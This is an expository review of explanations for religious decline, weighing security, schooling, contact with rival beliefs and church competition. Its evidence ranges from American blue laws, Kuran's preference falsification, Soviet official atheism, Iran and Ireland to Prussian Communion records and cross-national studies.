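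Olson, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets*, used counts for every American county in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010 to relate each county's diversity to later changes in its participation. A church that grows in the 1990s can't alter a county's diversity in 1990, so the overlap in how diversity and participation are calculated no longer produces the relationship directly. Greater diversity was followed by declines in participation. They describe the effect as large, and it persisted when they changed how they measured diversity and which other factors they allowed for.

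This is the best evidence on the question, and it goes against religious market theory in the country that inspired it. But it isn't an experiment. Counties that attract many newcomers probably become more diverse, and people who move often may lose touch with their church for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' beliefs. The result also doesn't establish that diversity works by making people less certain, as Berger thought. Olson has also explored whether diversity affects people's friendships. In a diverse county, a churchgoer's friends are more likely to attend other churches, so they would not notice if she stopped going to hers.

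Comparisons between countries are less clear. Opfinger found in *Two Sides of a Medal* that more diverse countries were less religious overall, but that this relationship weakened with income, education and democracy and became positive in the most developed countries. This could mean that people need some freedom and prosperity before they can choose between religions. But countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them gives weaker evidence than the changes within American counties.

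### Sunday shopping and other rivals

Chaves and Gorski criticised the research for ignoring the competition churches face from mass entertainment, sports teams, political parties and everything else that takes up people's free time. They also suspected that a church's closest religious rivals often belong to the same denomination, and that class and ethnicity divide believers into separate markets, so two churches in one town may not compete with each other.

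The clearest test of whether secular activities compete with churches comes from American "blue laws", which banned most shopping on Sundays. After a 1961 Supreme Court ruling, opponents often successfully challenged these laws in court as arbitrary. Arkansas, for example, allowed shops to sell film and flashbulbs on Sundays but not cameras. In *The Church vs. the Mall*, Gruber and Hungerman (2006) compared ten states that repealed their laws at different times between 1973 and 1998 with six states where the law didn't change. They used Catholics' and Protestants' answers to a long-running national survey that asks how often people attend services.

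Attendance fell by about 5% after a repeal, on a nine-step scale from "never" to "several times a week". The share of people who went every week fell by 15%, which would turn 20 weekly churchgoers into 17. The share who never went did not change, but more people went only a few times a year, so regular churchgoers seem to have gone less often rather than stopped.

Gruber and Hungerman tested whether states repealed the laws because people there were already losing interest in church. They found no sign of an unusual drop in the two years before a repeal, and the estimate grew slightly when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Membership of clubs and other non-religious groups didn't fall, so people weren't simply becoming less sociable. Church spending per member in four large Protestant denominations dropped by about 6%. Households also gave less to churches, but that finding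 relies on only three states that repealed their laws and is much less certain.

A rival attraction can therefore reduce attendance without any change in what people believe or how many churches there are. This agrees with Hirschle's finding that economic growth lowered religious practice in Europe but not religious values. Even if the wish for religion is as steady as Stark and Iannaccone supposed, churches could still empty because people have more to do on Sundays. Stolz (2020) reviews the newer explanations of religious decline in *Secularization theories in the twenty-first century*. In his own work, he has argued that churches decline as secular alternatives such as leisure, medicine and psychotherapy improve.

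A shopping law is repealed only once, so the direct effect can't account for a decline that lasts for generations. But other alternatives to church kept arriving, such as television and cheap travel. The effect of a repeal may also grow in later generations if children learn belief from what their parents do. Gruber and Hungerman did not follow the children, so their study doesn't show whether those who grew up after a repeal believed less.

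### What is left of the theory

The theory also claims that churches do better without state support. The evidence for this is mixed, but stronger than the evidence that diversity helps them. Iannaccone, Finke and Stark argued in *Deregulating Religion* (1997) that government policy explains major religious trends. Japan after the Second World War may be an example, since religious participation there rose as the state loosened its control.

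The pattern fits Protestant Europe fairly well. In the surveys that Chaves and Gorski reviewed, religious participation was lowest in Scandinavia, where the state was most closely tied to one church, and higher in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Iannaccone also found, in a comparison of Protestant countries, that participation was higher where people had more churches to choose from. When Mark Chaves and David Cann reanalysed his data, this link disappeared once they accounted for the extent of state involvement in religion. The economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary likewise found that participation was lower in countries where the state regulated religion more, but not higher in countries with more religious diversity.

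The theory that competition strengthens religion has most trouble explaining Catholic countries. Italy, Austria, Ireland and Poland each had one dominant church, yet people there believed and attended more than in Protestant countries. Defenders of the theory reply that conflict can substitute for competition, since a church that leads a national struggle has good reason to be energetic. That might explain Ireland and Poland, where Catholicism was tied to the struggle for national independence, but it doesn't explain Italy or Austria. It also makes the theory much less distinctive, because historians had long explained religious strength by political conflict.

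European history also fits poorly with the theory that competition strengthens religion. As states loosened their ties to churches and new denominations spread, attendance fell in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, as it did in Canada. In some places the state may have withdrawn because the population was already diverse, in which case pluralism caused deregulation rather than the reverse. Churches also did not always compete for individual members. During the Reformation, rulers chose the religion of their subjects, and Chaves and Gorski compare the rivalry between Catholics and Protestants to the Cold War.

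The defenders' main reply is that a free market takes time to work. Hagevi extends this argument to believers. He argues that Swedes who had to pray and study Christianity at school came to see religion as something to avoid and kept that attitude for life. Sweden replaced Christian instruction with teaching about world religions after a 1969 curriculum reform. Between 1986 and 2011, 14% of Swedes born from 1946 to 1964 called salvation important, compared with 23% of those born after 1976. Immigrant families account for part of this difference, but a difference remained when he allowed for them.

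Hagevi also calculated that the chance of two religious Swedes sharing a denomination fell from 0.87 in 1930 to 0.66 in 1999, which he takes as a sign of more competition. But the 1930 figure comes from a census of affiliation, and the 1999 figure from a count of people who attended services on one weekend. Members of the small free churches attend far more regularly than most Lutherans, so some of the fall would have appeared even if Sweden's religious make-up had stayed the same.

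Sweden's church attendance kept falling throughout. If a revival can always be a generation away, no amount of decline will count against the theory. The idea that security works through childhood has the same problem. Aarts and colleagues tested for a delay directly in 26 countries and regions in Europe and North America between 1981 and 2006. Hagevi reports that they found the number of years since deregulation made no difference to religious behaviour.

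In 1996 Finke and Stark also narrowed their claim, proposing that it matters whether people have any choice at all, but that further variety adds little. Chaves and Gorski find this plausible, but people in almost every modern country have long had some choice, so it can't explain why religion has declined since they gained it. Other defenders point out that diversity is a poor measure of competition. Chaves and Gorski agree, but add that this leaves the theory with little evidence, because nearly all of it came from studies of diversity.

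Adam Smith's point about idle clergy could apply to any creed whose teachers are paid by the state, including a secular one. But the Catholic countries show that a near-monopoly can keep people attending for generations, and the American counties give no reason to think that adding competitors would have helped. Officials who stop trying to persuade people, and more appealing things to do on Sundays, probably weaken a dominant value system more than a lack of rivals does.

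## State enforcement, hidden disbelief and sudden collapse

A state that pays people to teach a creed can also punish those who reject it. But punishment changes what people say more easily than what they think, so a country can look united behind a belief that many of its people have given up. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when fear of the consequences leads people to profess a belief they don't hold. He used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise even the people who lead them.

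### Why unbelievers stay quiet

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) assumes that people choose which side to support in public by weighing their reputation against their integrity. The more supporters a side has, the greater the rewards for supporting it. Pretending to support a side is unpleasant, and more so the further it is from a person's real views. People ignore which side they want to win, because one person's support almost never decides the outcome.

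Suppose a person's private sympathy for the opposition is *x*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and a share *S* of the population openly supports it. In the simplest version of the model, openly supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *cx* and supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + *c*(1 − *x*), where *c* is the weight the person gives to integrity. The person will speak out once *S* rises above

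*S*\* = ½ + *c*(½ − *x*).

Someone with *c* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.8 would speak out only after 35% of the others had. If everyone in a country were like this, they would all dislike the government and nobody would say so. Someone with *c* = 1 who rejected the government completely would speak out alone. Most dissidents are probably people like that.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used such thresholds to explain riots. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, uses an example with ten people to show how much can depend on one person's threshold.

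| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Threshold after one change | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |

At first, person 1 dissents alone. That puts open opposition at 10%, and no one else will join until it reaches at least 20%. Then person 2 has a bad experience with the police, and their threshold drops to 10%. They join person 1, which raises opposition to 20%, enough for person 3 to join. That makes 30%, and person 4 joins. This continues until everyone but person 10 is in open opposition. Eight of these nine people didn't change their minds, and a survey of public opinion taken the day before would have found one dissenter in ten.

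The cascade runs this far because there are no gaps between the thresholds. If each person's threshold were equally likely to be any multiple of ten from 0% to 100%, the chance of all ten people joining the opposition would be 1 in 11. With a hundred people and thresholds one percentage point apart, it would be 1 in 101. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's model with computer simulations, also treats cascades as possible but rare. A regime that most people secretly dislike may therefore last for decades.

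Kuran's main case in 1989 was the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA concluded in a study that Iran was an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

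Surprise alone is weak evidence for the theory, since observers might have been badly informed. Asking people afterwards doesn't help much, because once a regime has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to claim they always opposed it. Testing the theory requires records of what people thought in private before the collapse.

### The end of Soviet communism

Communism was the dominant value system of the Soviet Union and, after the Second World War, of Eastern Europe. Schools taught it, and anyone who wanted a good career had to profess it. Several ruling parties ran anonymous opinion surveys and kept the results secret. The East European surveys that have since come to light suggest that many people believed socialist institutions worked well, though there was far more doubt than people expressed in public. Opinion changed little until 1985, when faith in the system began to fall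 quickly.

Before the mid-1980s, then, open support for communism was partly sincere. People who despised their rulers tended to blame corrupt leaders rather than the doctrine, and even most East European dissidents favoured some form of socialism. The surveys can't show exactly how many people sincerely believed, because respondents may not have trusted the party's promise of anonymity. They also don't establish how many Soviet citizens still believed.

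The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev then launched economic reforms, in effect admitting that the system would not overtake the West, and let people discuss its faults. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks contact with richer, freer societies did much of the damage. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he argues that such contact endangers totalitarian regimes because it makes people, including those in power, doubt the official doctrine. Communism was especially vulnerable because it promised prosperity in this life, and visitors to West Berlin could see that the West was richer.

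In a blog post, Caplan (2010) blamed the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev", who were not ruthless enough to stay in power. He suggested that Stalin would have killed a few million people, eventually including anyone who had visited the West. China's experience supports his point about force, since its rulers sent the army against protesters in June 1989 and kept power. But China also traded heavily with rich countries afterwards, so contact with them need not bring down a ruling party that is willing to shoot protesters and drops the economic part of its doctrine.

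Once people in Eastern Europe saw that they could protest safely, open support for communist rule collapsed within months. In May 1989 the East German government falsified the results of local elections and announced that almost 99% of voters had backed its candidates. On 7 October, crowds in East Berlin chanted Gorbachev's nickname during his visit, and the police responded with restraint. The Berlin Wall opened 33 days later. In the free election of March 1990, the renamed communist party won 16% of the vote.

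Almost nobody outside the region expected the Soviet Union to follow. *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2011), an article in Foreign Policy, notes that even Richard Pipes, a leading American historian of Russia, called the revolution "unexpected". The party surveys suggest that private faith had been falling for about four years when the Wall opened, so the sudden change was in what people were willing to say.

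### Seventy years of official atheism

While it enforced communism, the Soviet state also tried to remove religion, with far less success. *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese 2004) describes the campaign. The number of open Orthodox churches fell from 54,000 in 1914 to 4,200 in 1941. The authorities executed priests and sent believers to labour camps. Schools told pupils to convert a relative to atheism as homework, and for a time the government replaced the seven-day week with a six-day one so that people would have to work on most Sundays.

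Emelian Yaroslavsky, who ran the League of Militant Atheists, had the 1937 census ask about religion to show how well the campaign against religion was working. Just over 56% of people said they were believers, and the government abandoned the analysis. Many believers must have hidden their faith from a state that was killing priests, so the true figure was probably higher. Froese contrasts the 56% with nearly 100% in 1900, but the tsars had enforced religion, and Russians at that time attended church less than most Europeans. Part of the apparent drop may be people who had never believed and could now say so.

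Later Soviet figures are even harder to trust. A survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in the 1960s classed only 22% as religious, while religious groups estimated the figure for the whole country at about half. It also classed 12% as active atheists who tried to convert others. At that rate, there would have been about 29 million active atheists across the country, but the official atheist organisation had 1.8 million members. The survey classed no respondents with higher education as religious, compared with 69% of those who couldn't read. Education may have made people less religious, but educated people also had the most to lose by admitting belief.

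Froese argues that official atheism failed partly because it attacked claims that believers weren't making. Propagandists presented the tractor as an alternative to the cross, but peasants fixed crosses to their tractors. Scientists avoided the subject, so lecturers who knew little about science or religion had to defend atheism. When audiences asked why a socialist society had so many neglected children, the lecturers had no answer. Like the idle clergy Adam Smith described, they had no need to persuade anyone.

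Persecution also made some people more religious. *Subversive Atheism* (Freeze 2012) suggests that early Soviet policy enabled a religious upsurge in the 1920s. According to *Dreams of Secularization* (Froese 2008), Yaroslavsky himself told Stalin that religion was like a nail that goes in deeper the harder you hit it. Small Protestant groups did well because they had learned under the tsars how to hide. They held Sunday school at children's birthday parties and preached at funerals. If people judge sincerity by sacrifice, the risks these Protestants took also made them persuasive.

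Most families took fewer risks. According to Russians' later memories of their childhoods, by 1970 only 4% of parents went to church, and only half of those brought their children. In Western Europe, children went at least as often as their parents. Soviet parents who believed therefore had to pass on their faith mostly at home, and their children rarely saw them practice it in public.

After communism fell, religion returned. Froese's *After Atheism* (2004) estimates that about 100 million people across the former Soviet Union had joined a religious group for the first time in thirty years. The growth came as governments lifted restrictions, which fits religious market theory, but it was no greater in countries with a wider variety of religions. According to Thomas Bremer's review (2011), Froese's book on the subject mainly argues that religion recovered because one religious community in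 each region had held a monopoly and regained the state's support.

Some of the revival was probably hidden belief coming into the open, as Kuran's theory suggests, but the timing doesn't fit well for Russia. Gene Zubovich, in *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again*, writes that about two thirds of Russians claimed no religion in 1991, when they could already say what they liked, and that 71% now identify as Orthodox, so most of that rise must be people taking on a new identity. But Pew found in the mid-2010s that only about 6% of Orthodox Russians went to church weekly. In Georgia, nearly nine in ten people now call themselves Orthodox. In both countries the Orthodox Church offered a national identity to replace the Soviet one, which probably explains why the young there are not less religious than the old.

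### Why East Germany stayed secular

East Germany is the one clear case in which a communist state left a lasting majority of unbelievers. More than nine in ten people there belonged to a church in 1950, but only about a third did by 1989, and no revival followed. In an international survey in 2008, 52% of people in the former East Germany said they did not believe in God, compared with about 3% of Poles.

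One reason may be that the East German state copied a ceremony its people valued. In 1954 it promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony, as a rival to Protestant confirmation, and pupils who refused it risked losing a place at university. Within a few years most teenagers took part. Froese gives figures for a similar ceremony in Estonia, which was also mainly Lutheran. In 1957, 36 young people took part in it and 10,000 were confirmed in church. By 1961, 7,000 took part and 2,730 were confirmed, and by 1970 fewer than 500 teenagers were confirmed. Families that skipped confirmation also gave up one of the few religious things lukewarm Lutherans did.

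In Poland, the Catholic Church kept its own bishops, seminaries and parishes, and people associated it with resistance to foreign rule. Millions of people could oppose the government by going to Mass, where they could see how many others were doing the same. East Germany's Protestant churches had no such link with national independence, and about three million people, including many of those who disliked the regime most, left for the West before the Wall went up in 1961.

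Being Catholic was not enough on its own to keep a country religious. The Czechs were also mostly Catholic before communism, but they are now far less religious than the Slovaks. Many Czechs associated the Catholic Church with Austrian rule. It seems to matter whether people see their church as on their side against the state, but this explanation is hard to separate from others with only a few countries to compare.

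The Polish church has since lost much of this advantage. It helped bring in strict abortion laws and grew close to the nationalist party that governed from 2015 to 2023. According to the Polish polling institute CBOS, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who practised their religion regularly fell from 69% in 1992 to 23% in 2021.

### Compulsory religion in Iran

After 1979, Iran's new rulers imposed Islamic law and required women to cover their hair. Courts could sentence people to death for leaving Islam. The 2016 census recorded more than 99% of Iranians as Muslim, but this is weak evidence of what they believed, because denying the faith was so dangerous.

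GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, tried to get around this fear in 2020 with an anonymous online survey, which about 40,000 people in Iran answered. Only 32% identified with Shia Islam, the official religion, while 22% said they had no religion and 9% said they were atheists. But 78% said they believed in God.

GAMAAN weighted its sample to match the population, but it recruited respondents through links shared on social media and messaging apps. People who dislike the regime may be more likely to see such a link and trust it. If Iranians who had stopped identifying as Shia were three times as likely to answer as those who still did, the true Shia share would be about 59% instead of 32%. The survey also found that 8% of respondents identified with Zoroastrianism, the religion of ancient Persia. That would be millions of people, but the census counts about 25,000. Most of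 these respondents were probably expressing pride in Iran's past or dislike of its rulers.

A government survey points in the same direction. Iran's culture ministry found in 2023 that about 73% of people wanted to separate religion from the state, up from about 31% in 2015, according to results leaked to BBC Persian. Respondents had reason to give a government interviewer the official answer, so the true figure may be higher. But people can want a secular state and keep their faith, and some devout Iranians may think that clerical rule has harmed Islam. It seems safe to conclude that far fewer than 99% of Iranians are committed Muslims, though nobody knows the actual share.

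Compulsory headscarves also make dissent unusually easy to see, because any passer-by can notice a woman who uncovers her hair in the street. Each woman who does so makes it slightly safer for the next. After the protests of 2022, which began when a young woman died in the custody of the morality police, many women in Iranian cities stopped covering their hair.

### Backlash in Quebec, Ireland and the United States

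A church's power can drive members away even when the state doesn't force anyone to attend. Until the 1960s, the Catholic Church ran most schools and hospitals for French speakers in Quebec. The provincial government then took them over, and weekly attendance at Mass fell from more than 80% of Catholics to under half in about fifteen years. Affiliation lasted much longer. In the 2001 census, 83% of people in Quebec still identified as Catholic, but by 2021 only 54% did.

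In Ireland, the share of Catholics who went to Mass weekly fell from about nine in ten in the early 1970s to about a third by the 2010s. In the 1990s the public learned that bishops had protected priests who abused children. But attendance had already begun to slip, and Ireland was becoming rich in the 1990s, so rising security could explain part of the drop.

Irish referendums help to distinguish a change of mind from a loss of fear, because people vote in secret. In 1983, 67% voted to put a ban on abortion in the constitution, and in 2018, 66% voted to remove it. If most Irish people had only been pretending to agree with the Church, the first vote should have failed. Private opinion changed, and it took 35 years, long enough for much of the 1983 electorate to have died. East Germany's collapse took months because private opinion had already changed.

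The sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer made the American version of this argument in 2002. The share of Americans with no religion had doubled in the 1990s, from about 7% to 14%. Hout and Fischer showed that the rise was concentrated among liberals and moderates, and that most of the newly unaffiliated still held fairly conventional religious beliefs. They concluded that many had stopped calling themselves religious because they associated religion with the conservative politics of the religious right.

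Someone who is becoming secular for other reasons may also become more liberal, which would produce the same pattern. But later experiments support Hout and Fischer, since Democrats who read about politicians mixing religion with politics became more likely to say they had no religion. Politics explains the loss of affiliation better than the loss of belief, though, and it can't explain why religion declined in countries without a religious right. It may still matter for the next generation, because parents who leave a church over its politics give their children few religious habits to copy.

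### When pretence turns into belief

Preference falsification can eventually make an enforced belief sincere. People who hide their doubts also keep quiet about the reasons for them. Their children grow up hearing only the approved arguments, and after a few generations many people can't think of an alternative. Kuran expects this to happen where nobody dissents openly, few ideas arrive from abroad and people have to rely on others for what they know.

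His example is India's caste system, which lasted for many centuries with little state force because neighbours and customers punished anyone who broke its rules. The doctrine of karma taught that people deserved their rank because of their conduct in earlier lives, which nobody could check. Some low-ranking Indians admitted doubts to close friends, but many really believed the doctrine. Widespread public criticism began in the nineteenth century, as more Indians learned about European movements for equality.

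Soviet communism lacked most of these protections. Citizens could compare its promises with the goods in the shops, dissidents and foreign broadcasts spread other ideas, and punishment depended on leaders who could lose their nerve. A belief that ordinary people enforce on each other is harder to get rid of, because no single leader can end the punishment.

Compulsion also weakens the signals that persuade children to believe. If everyone must attend a ceremony, attending is no evidence of sincerity, so parents who do believe have trouble showing it. This would help explain why official doctrines produce so few enthusiasts, although nobody has tested it directly.

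Enforcement seems better at stopping people from passing on a belief than at starting a new one. East Germans dropped communism within months but kept the religious unbelief that forty years of communist rule had left them. Unbelief can survive without schools or police because parents without a religion almost always raise children without one.

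## Tests that set the explanations against each other

Western Europe became secular without the kind of force that communist governments used against believers. Incomes, schooling and contact with other beliefs all increased there at about the same time, so a researcher who measures only one of them may credit it with the effects of another. The most useful studies measure several of them in the same places over decades.

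### Income and schooling in Germany

Protestant pastors in Germany reported each year how many people had taken Communion, usually working it out from the number of wafers used. In *Not the Opium of the People*, Becker and Woessmann (2013) compared these reports with local incomes in 175 Prussian counties between 1886 and 1911. They used Communions per Protestant to measure church attendance, since the custom was to take Communion about once a year. In the 89 counties with figures for both years, Communions fell from 51 to 44 per 100 Protestants. Church membership barely changed, and almost 99% of people still belonged to a church in 1910.

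Becker and Woessmann measured income by the pay of male elementary-school teachers, which came mostly from local contributions and so reflected local prosperity. In 1886, a county where teachers earned 10% more had about 9 fewer Communions per 100 Protestants. If higher income had caused that whole difference, the growth in teachers' pay by 1911, about 22% after inflation, should have reduced Communions by about 18 per 100 Protestants, but they fell by only 6 or 7.

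Comparing each county with itself over time removed the link between higher pay and lower church attendance. Counties where pay rose faster than the Prussian average did not lose churchgoers faster than average, either at the time or five years later. Falling attendance did not predict higher pay either, so there was no sign that leaving the church made people richer.

Teachers' pay is a rough measure of income, and Becker and Woessmann had to estimate part of it. The figures for 1886 and 1891 left out housing allowances, and those for 1911 did not separate men from women. Such errors matter more when researchers study changes over time, and they tend to hide a real effect. But using the wages of day labourers, available for 1892 and 1901, gave the same result.

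A better objection from defenders of the security explanation is that comparing each county with the Prussian average removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as the national sickness and old-age insurance that Germany introduced in the 1880s. A five-year gap is also too short for the effect of a safe childhood to show. The study therefore counts against the idea that rising income quickly empties churches, but it is little evidence for or against an effect from security that builds up over a generation.

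*Education and religious participation* (Becker, Nagler and Woessmann, 2017) used the same church records for 61 German cities between 1890 and 1930, and added data on schooling. Because nearly all children already went to elementary school, the study looked at enrolment in advanced schools, which taught mainly upper-class children up to the age of 18. Cities with more pupils in these schools had higher church attendance. But when enrolment rose within a city, attendance fell, by roughly 1.5 Communions per 100 Protestants for a rise of about one pupil per 100 residents. Hungerman's Canadian data showed the same reversal. The likely reason is that conservative places valued both school and church.

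Here schooling predicted attendance better than the other explanations did. Three measures of income did not predict it, and neither did city size, spending on poor relief or votes for the Social Democrats, whose clubs might have competed with churches. The drop in attendance was clearest about ten years after enrolment rose, while changes in attendance did not predict later enrolment.

Schooling still explains only part of the decline. In the 24 cities with figures for both 1890 and 1913, communions fell by 4.6 per 100 Protestants. Becker and colleagues calculated that the fall would have been smaller by 1.3 per 100 if enrolment in every city had changed only as much as it did in a city near the bottom of the range of changes.

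They also compared types of school. The classical *Gymnasium*, which concentrated on Latin and Greek, seemed to reduce attendance at least as much as the *Oberrealschule*, which concentrated on science. They inferred that advanced schools weakened religion by teaching pupils to think critically rather than by teaching scientific facts. The estimates for each type are imprecise, but they agree with the other evidence that few people give up religion because they think science has refuted it.

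The schools themselves may not have caused the decline. Only about 2% of residents were pupils, and the number of Communions lost was larger than the number of pupils gained, even though most Protestants took Communion once a year or less. So either pupils influenced their families, or rising enrolment was a sign that a city's middle class was changing its outlook anyway. To address this, Becker and colleagues counted only the changes in enrolment that came from schools opening and closing. The estimated effect grew, but the estimate for all advanced schools together was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

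### School spending in ten democracies

Franck and Iannaccone (2014), in *Religious decline in the 20th century West*, similarly tested the explanations against each other across countries. They estimated church attendance in ten Western democracies from 1925 to 1990, using surveys that asked adults how often they had gone to church as children and how often their parents had gone at that time. Changes in income, education, industrialization, urbanization and family life did not explain the decline, and the growth of the welfare state explained little of it. But attendance fell when governments spent more on schools, and not because people got more education. They suggest that governments weakened religion by controlling what schools taught.

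This partly conflicts with the German and Canadian results, in which more schooling did reduce religion. Ten countries may be too few to separate the effect of schooling from that of everything else that was growing. Franck and Iannaccone have also changed their conclusions since an early draft, *Why did religiosity decrease in the Western World during the twentieth century?*, in which they blamed the welfare state. They inferred what schools taught from spending figures, and the inference suits Iannaccone's own theory that state involvement harms churches.

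People may also misremember how often their parents went to church fifty years earlier. *Looking Backward* (Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone, 2025) extended the method to 66 countries and checked for this. Surveys from 1991, 1998, 2008 and 2018 gave similar figures for the same past years, and the paper reports that the remembered figures agreed with surveys from the time where both existed. People may still exaggerate their childhood attendance, but they seem to do so consistently.

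With these longer records, Barro and colleagues could see that attendance rose during wars and depressions, as the security explanation predicts. The end of communism had no systematic effect on attendance, although governments lifted many restrictions on churches. This is hard to explain with religious market theory, and it fits the pattern in Russia, where many people took up an Orthodox identity but few went to church.

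The Second Vatican Council, which modernised Catholic worship between 1962 and 1965, had a clearer effect. Catholic attendance then fell relative to that of other denominations. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the economists compared countries that were mostly Catholic in 1900 with the rest and found that the Catholic countries did not stand out before 1965. Neither security nor schooling should cause a sudden break in one denomination. Iannaccone's theory of strict churches might explain it, because the Church had relaxed some of its demands. But in 1968 the Pope confirmed the ban on contraception, and Catholics who left over that were rejecting a strict rule. The timing alone can't easily separate these two causes.

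### Whether wealth or unbelief came first

If prosperity makes countries secular, they should grow rich before they secularize. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, found that secularization came first.

Ruck and colleagues tested whether the unimportance of religion in a country predicted its later GDP per person, or whether GDP per person predicted the later unimportance of religion. Nobody ran worldwide surveys of religion in 1920, so they took surveys from 1990 to 2014 in 109 countries, grouped the respondents by decade of birth and scored each group on how unimportant religion was to them. They then used the score of people born in the 1920s as their country's score for the 1920s.

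A secularization score one standard deviation higher was associated with GDP per person about $1,000 higher after ten years, $2,800 higher after twenty and $5,000 higher after thirty. Neither GDP nor enrolment in higher education predicted later secularization. Ruck and colleagues concluded that economic growth had not caused secularization.

When they added tolerance of divorce, abortion, homosexuality and suicide to the analysis, the $2,800 fell to about $100, while tolerance strongly predicted growth. They therefore did not conclude that unbelief makes countries rich, and suggested that respect for individual rights brings more people, especially women, into the economy.

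The dates in this study are much less certain than the results suggest. The main analysis uses people born in the 1950s to represent that decade, so it uses their later unbelief to predict economic growth in the 1960s, when they were children and can't have caused it. Moving the scores forward by ten or twenty years, so that they represented teenagers or young adults, left the conclusion unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also suggests that both series change too smoothly to show which moved first.

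Each generation's score could also be predicted almost exactly from an earlier generation's, which left little for GDP to explain, so a slow effect of growing prosperity could easily go unnoticed. The method also depends on religiosity staying fairly stable through life, because people born in the 1920s were about 70 when they answered. Ruck and colleagues checked whether the gaps between generations stayed the same from survey to survey, and in about nine out of ten countries they did. But the gaps would also stay the same if everyone became more religious with age at the same rate. Evidence from Europe and America makes such an ageing effect unlikely there, but there is less evidence for the rest of the world.

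Zhirkov and Inglehart also found that infant mortality predicted religious decline better than national income did, so the Prussian results and those of Ruck and colleagues count mainly against the claim that income itself makes people secular.

### The American exception

By the 1990s, the United States was the main reason to doubt that modern societies become secular. Stark and Iannaccone pointed out that Americans admired science and went to college in large numbers, yet church membership had reached a record high.

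Proponents of each explanation had an answer for American religiosity, some better than others. Norris and Inglehart pointed to inequality, and religious market theorists to the many competing churches. Berger's early theory had the most trouble, since it implied that a country with so much religious variety should have lost its faith first. The schooling explanation did little better, because the United States was the best-educated large country in the world and also among the most devout rich ones. Franck and Iannaccone's idea that what schools teach matters may explain the mismatch, since many American public schools held prayers or Bible readings until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1962 and 1963.

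Then Americans began to leave religion too. The share who never went to church doubled from 13% in 1990 to 26% in 2014, according to figures Lang and colleagues take from Voas and Chaves. In their 2016 article, Voas and Chaves argued that scholars had paid too much attention to how religious Americans were and too little to the trend. For decades, each generation of Americans had been less religious than the one before, just as in Europe. The decline was slow and began from a high level, so people mistook it for stability.

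The sociologists Landon Schnabel and Sean Bock disagreed in 2017, finding that the share of Americans with intense religion, such as those who attended more than once a week or took the Bible literally, had hardly changed. The decline in American religion came from moderate believers. Intense religion was shrinking or already rare in comparable countries, so Schnabel and Bock thought America was becoming more exceptional. Voas and Chaves replied that even intense religion was declining in the United States.

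The dispute is about how religion declines as well as how fast. In Voas's model the devout group shrinks first, whereas Schnabel and Bock described a country losing its moderately religious people while a devout core persisted. Subcultures that keep their children in the faith, or strict churches with committed members, could produce the pattern Schnabel and Bock described.

The evidence on certain belief favours Voas and Chaves. Lang and colleagues cite figures from Inglehart showing that in 2018, 65% of Americans aged 65 and over believed in God without a doubt, compared with 39% of those aged 18 to 34. Unless the young become more certain as they age, which American generations have not done so far, certain belief will become rarer as older people die. But certain believers far outnumber people who attend services several times a week, so a small core could still hold steady.

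The older explanations don't easily account for the decline of religion in the United States. If inequality had kept the country devout, the generations that left religion in the largest numbers should have been more religious than their parents, because American incomes have become less equal since the 1970s.

Liberals' departure is also hard to reconcile with religious market theory. If they left because they disliked the politics of conservative churches, the theory predicts that more liberal churches would have attracted them. But liberal churches already existed in almost every town, and they lost members faster than conservative ones.

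Contact with rival beliefs fits the later evidence better, since diverse American counties lost churchgoers first. But the model of competing groups assumes a constant pull, which is too slow to explain the 1990s, when the share of Americans with no religion doubled in ten years. At the speed of the Dutch decline, that doubling would have taken about 32 years. Something must have made religion less attractive quite suddenly, and the political backlash that Hout and Fischer described has the right timing.

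### What each explanation gets right

These tests took place mostly in Europe, North America and other countries that Europeans settled. *Religious centrality across 22 countries* (2025) criticizes the wider evidence on the same grounds, noting that between 70% and 100% of the cases in Norris and Inglehart's analyses are societies of European ancestry. An explanation that holds in German cities might fail in Indonesia. Stolz and colleagues found similar stages of decline in countries of several religions, but they say that the causal mechanisms behind them "have yet to be disentangled".

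| Explanation | What it predicts | Results for it | Results against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising security | Religion declines among people who grow up safe and recovers when life becomes dangerous | Religion declined faster in safer countries (Zhirkov and Inglehart); attendance rose in wars and depressions (Barro and colleagues) | Faster income growth did not empty Prussian churches faster (Becker and Woessmann); GDP did not predict later secularization (Ruck and colleagues); Americans became less religious while inequality grew |
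| Schooling | People who spend longer in school, and their communities, become less religious | Attendance fell in German cities after enrolment rose (Becker and colleagues); Canadian school-leaving laws reduced affiliation (Hungerman) | Education did not explain the decline in ten democracies (Franck and Iannaccone); educated America stayed devout until the 1990s |
| Contact with rival beliefs | Religion declines first where people meet many other beliefs | Diverse American counties later lost more churchgoers (Olson and colleagues) | The United States was both diverse and devout for most of its history; evangelicals stayed committed among people who disagreed with them (Christian Smith) |
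| Competition between churches | Participation rises when the state stops favouring or restricting churches | Participation is lower in Protestant countries where the state is more involved in religion (Chaves and Gorski) | Attendance did not systematically change after communism ended (Barro and colleagues); American religion declined without new limits on competition |

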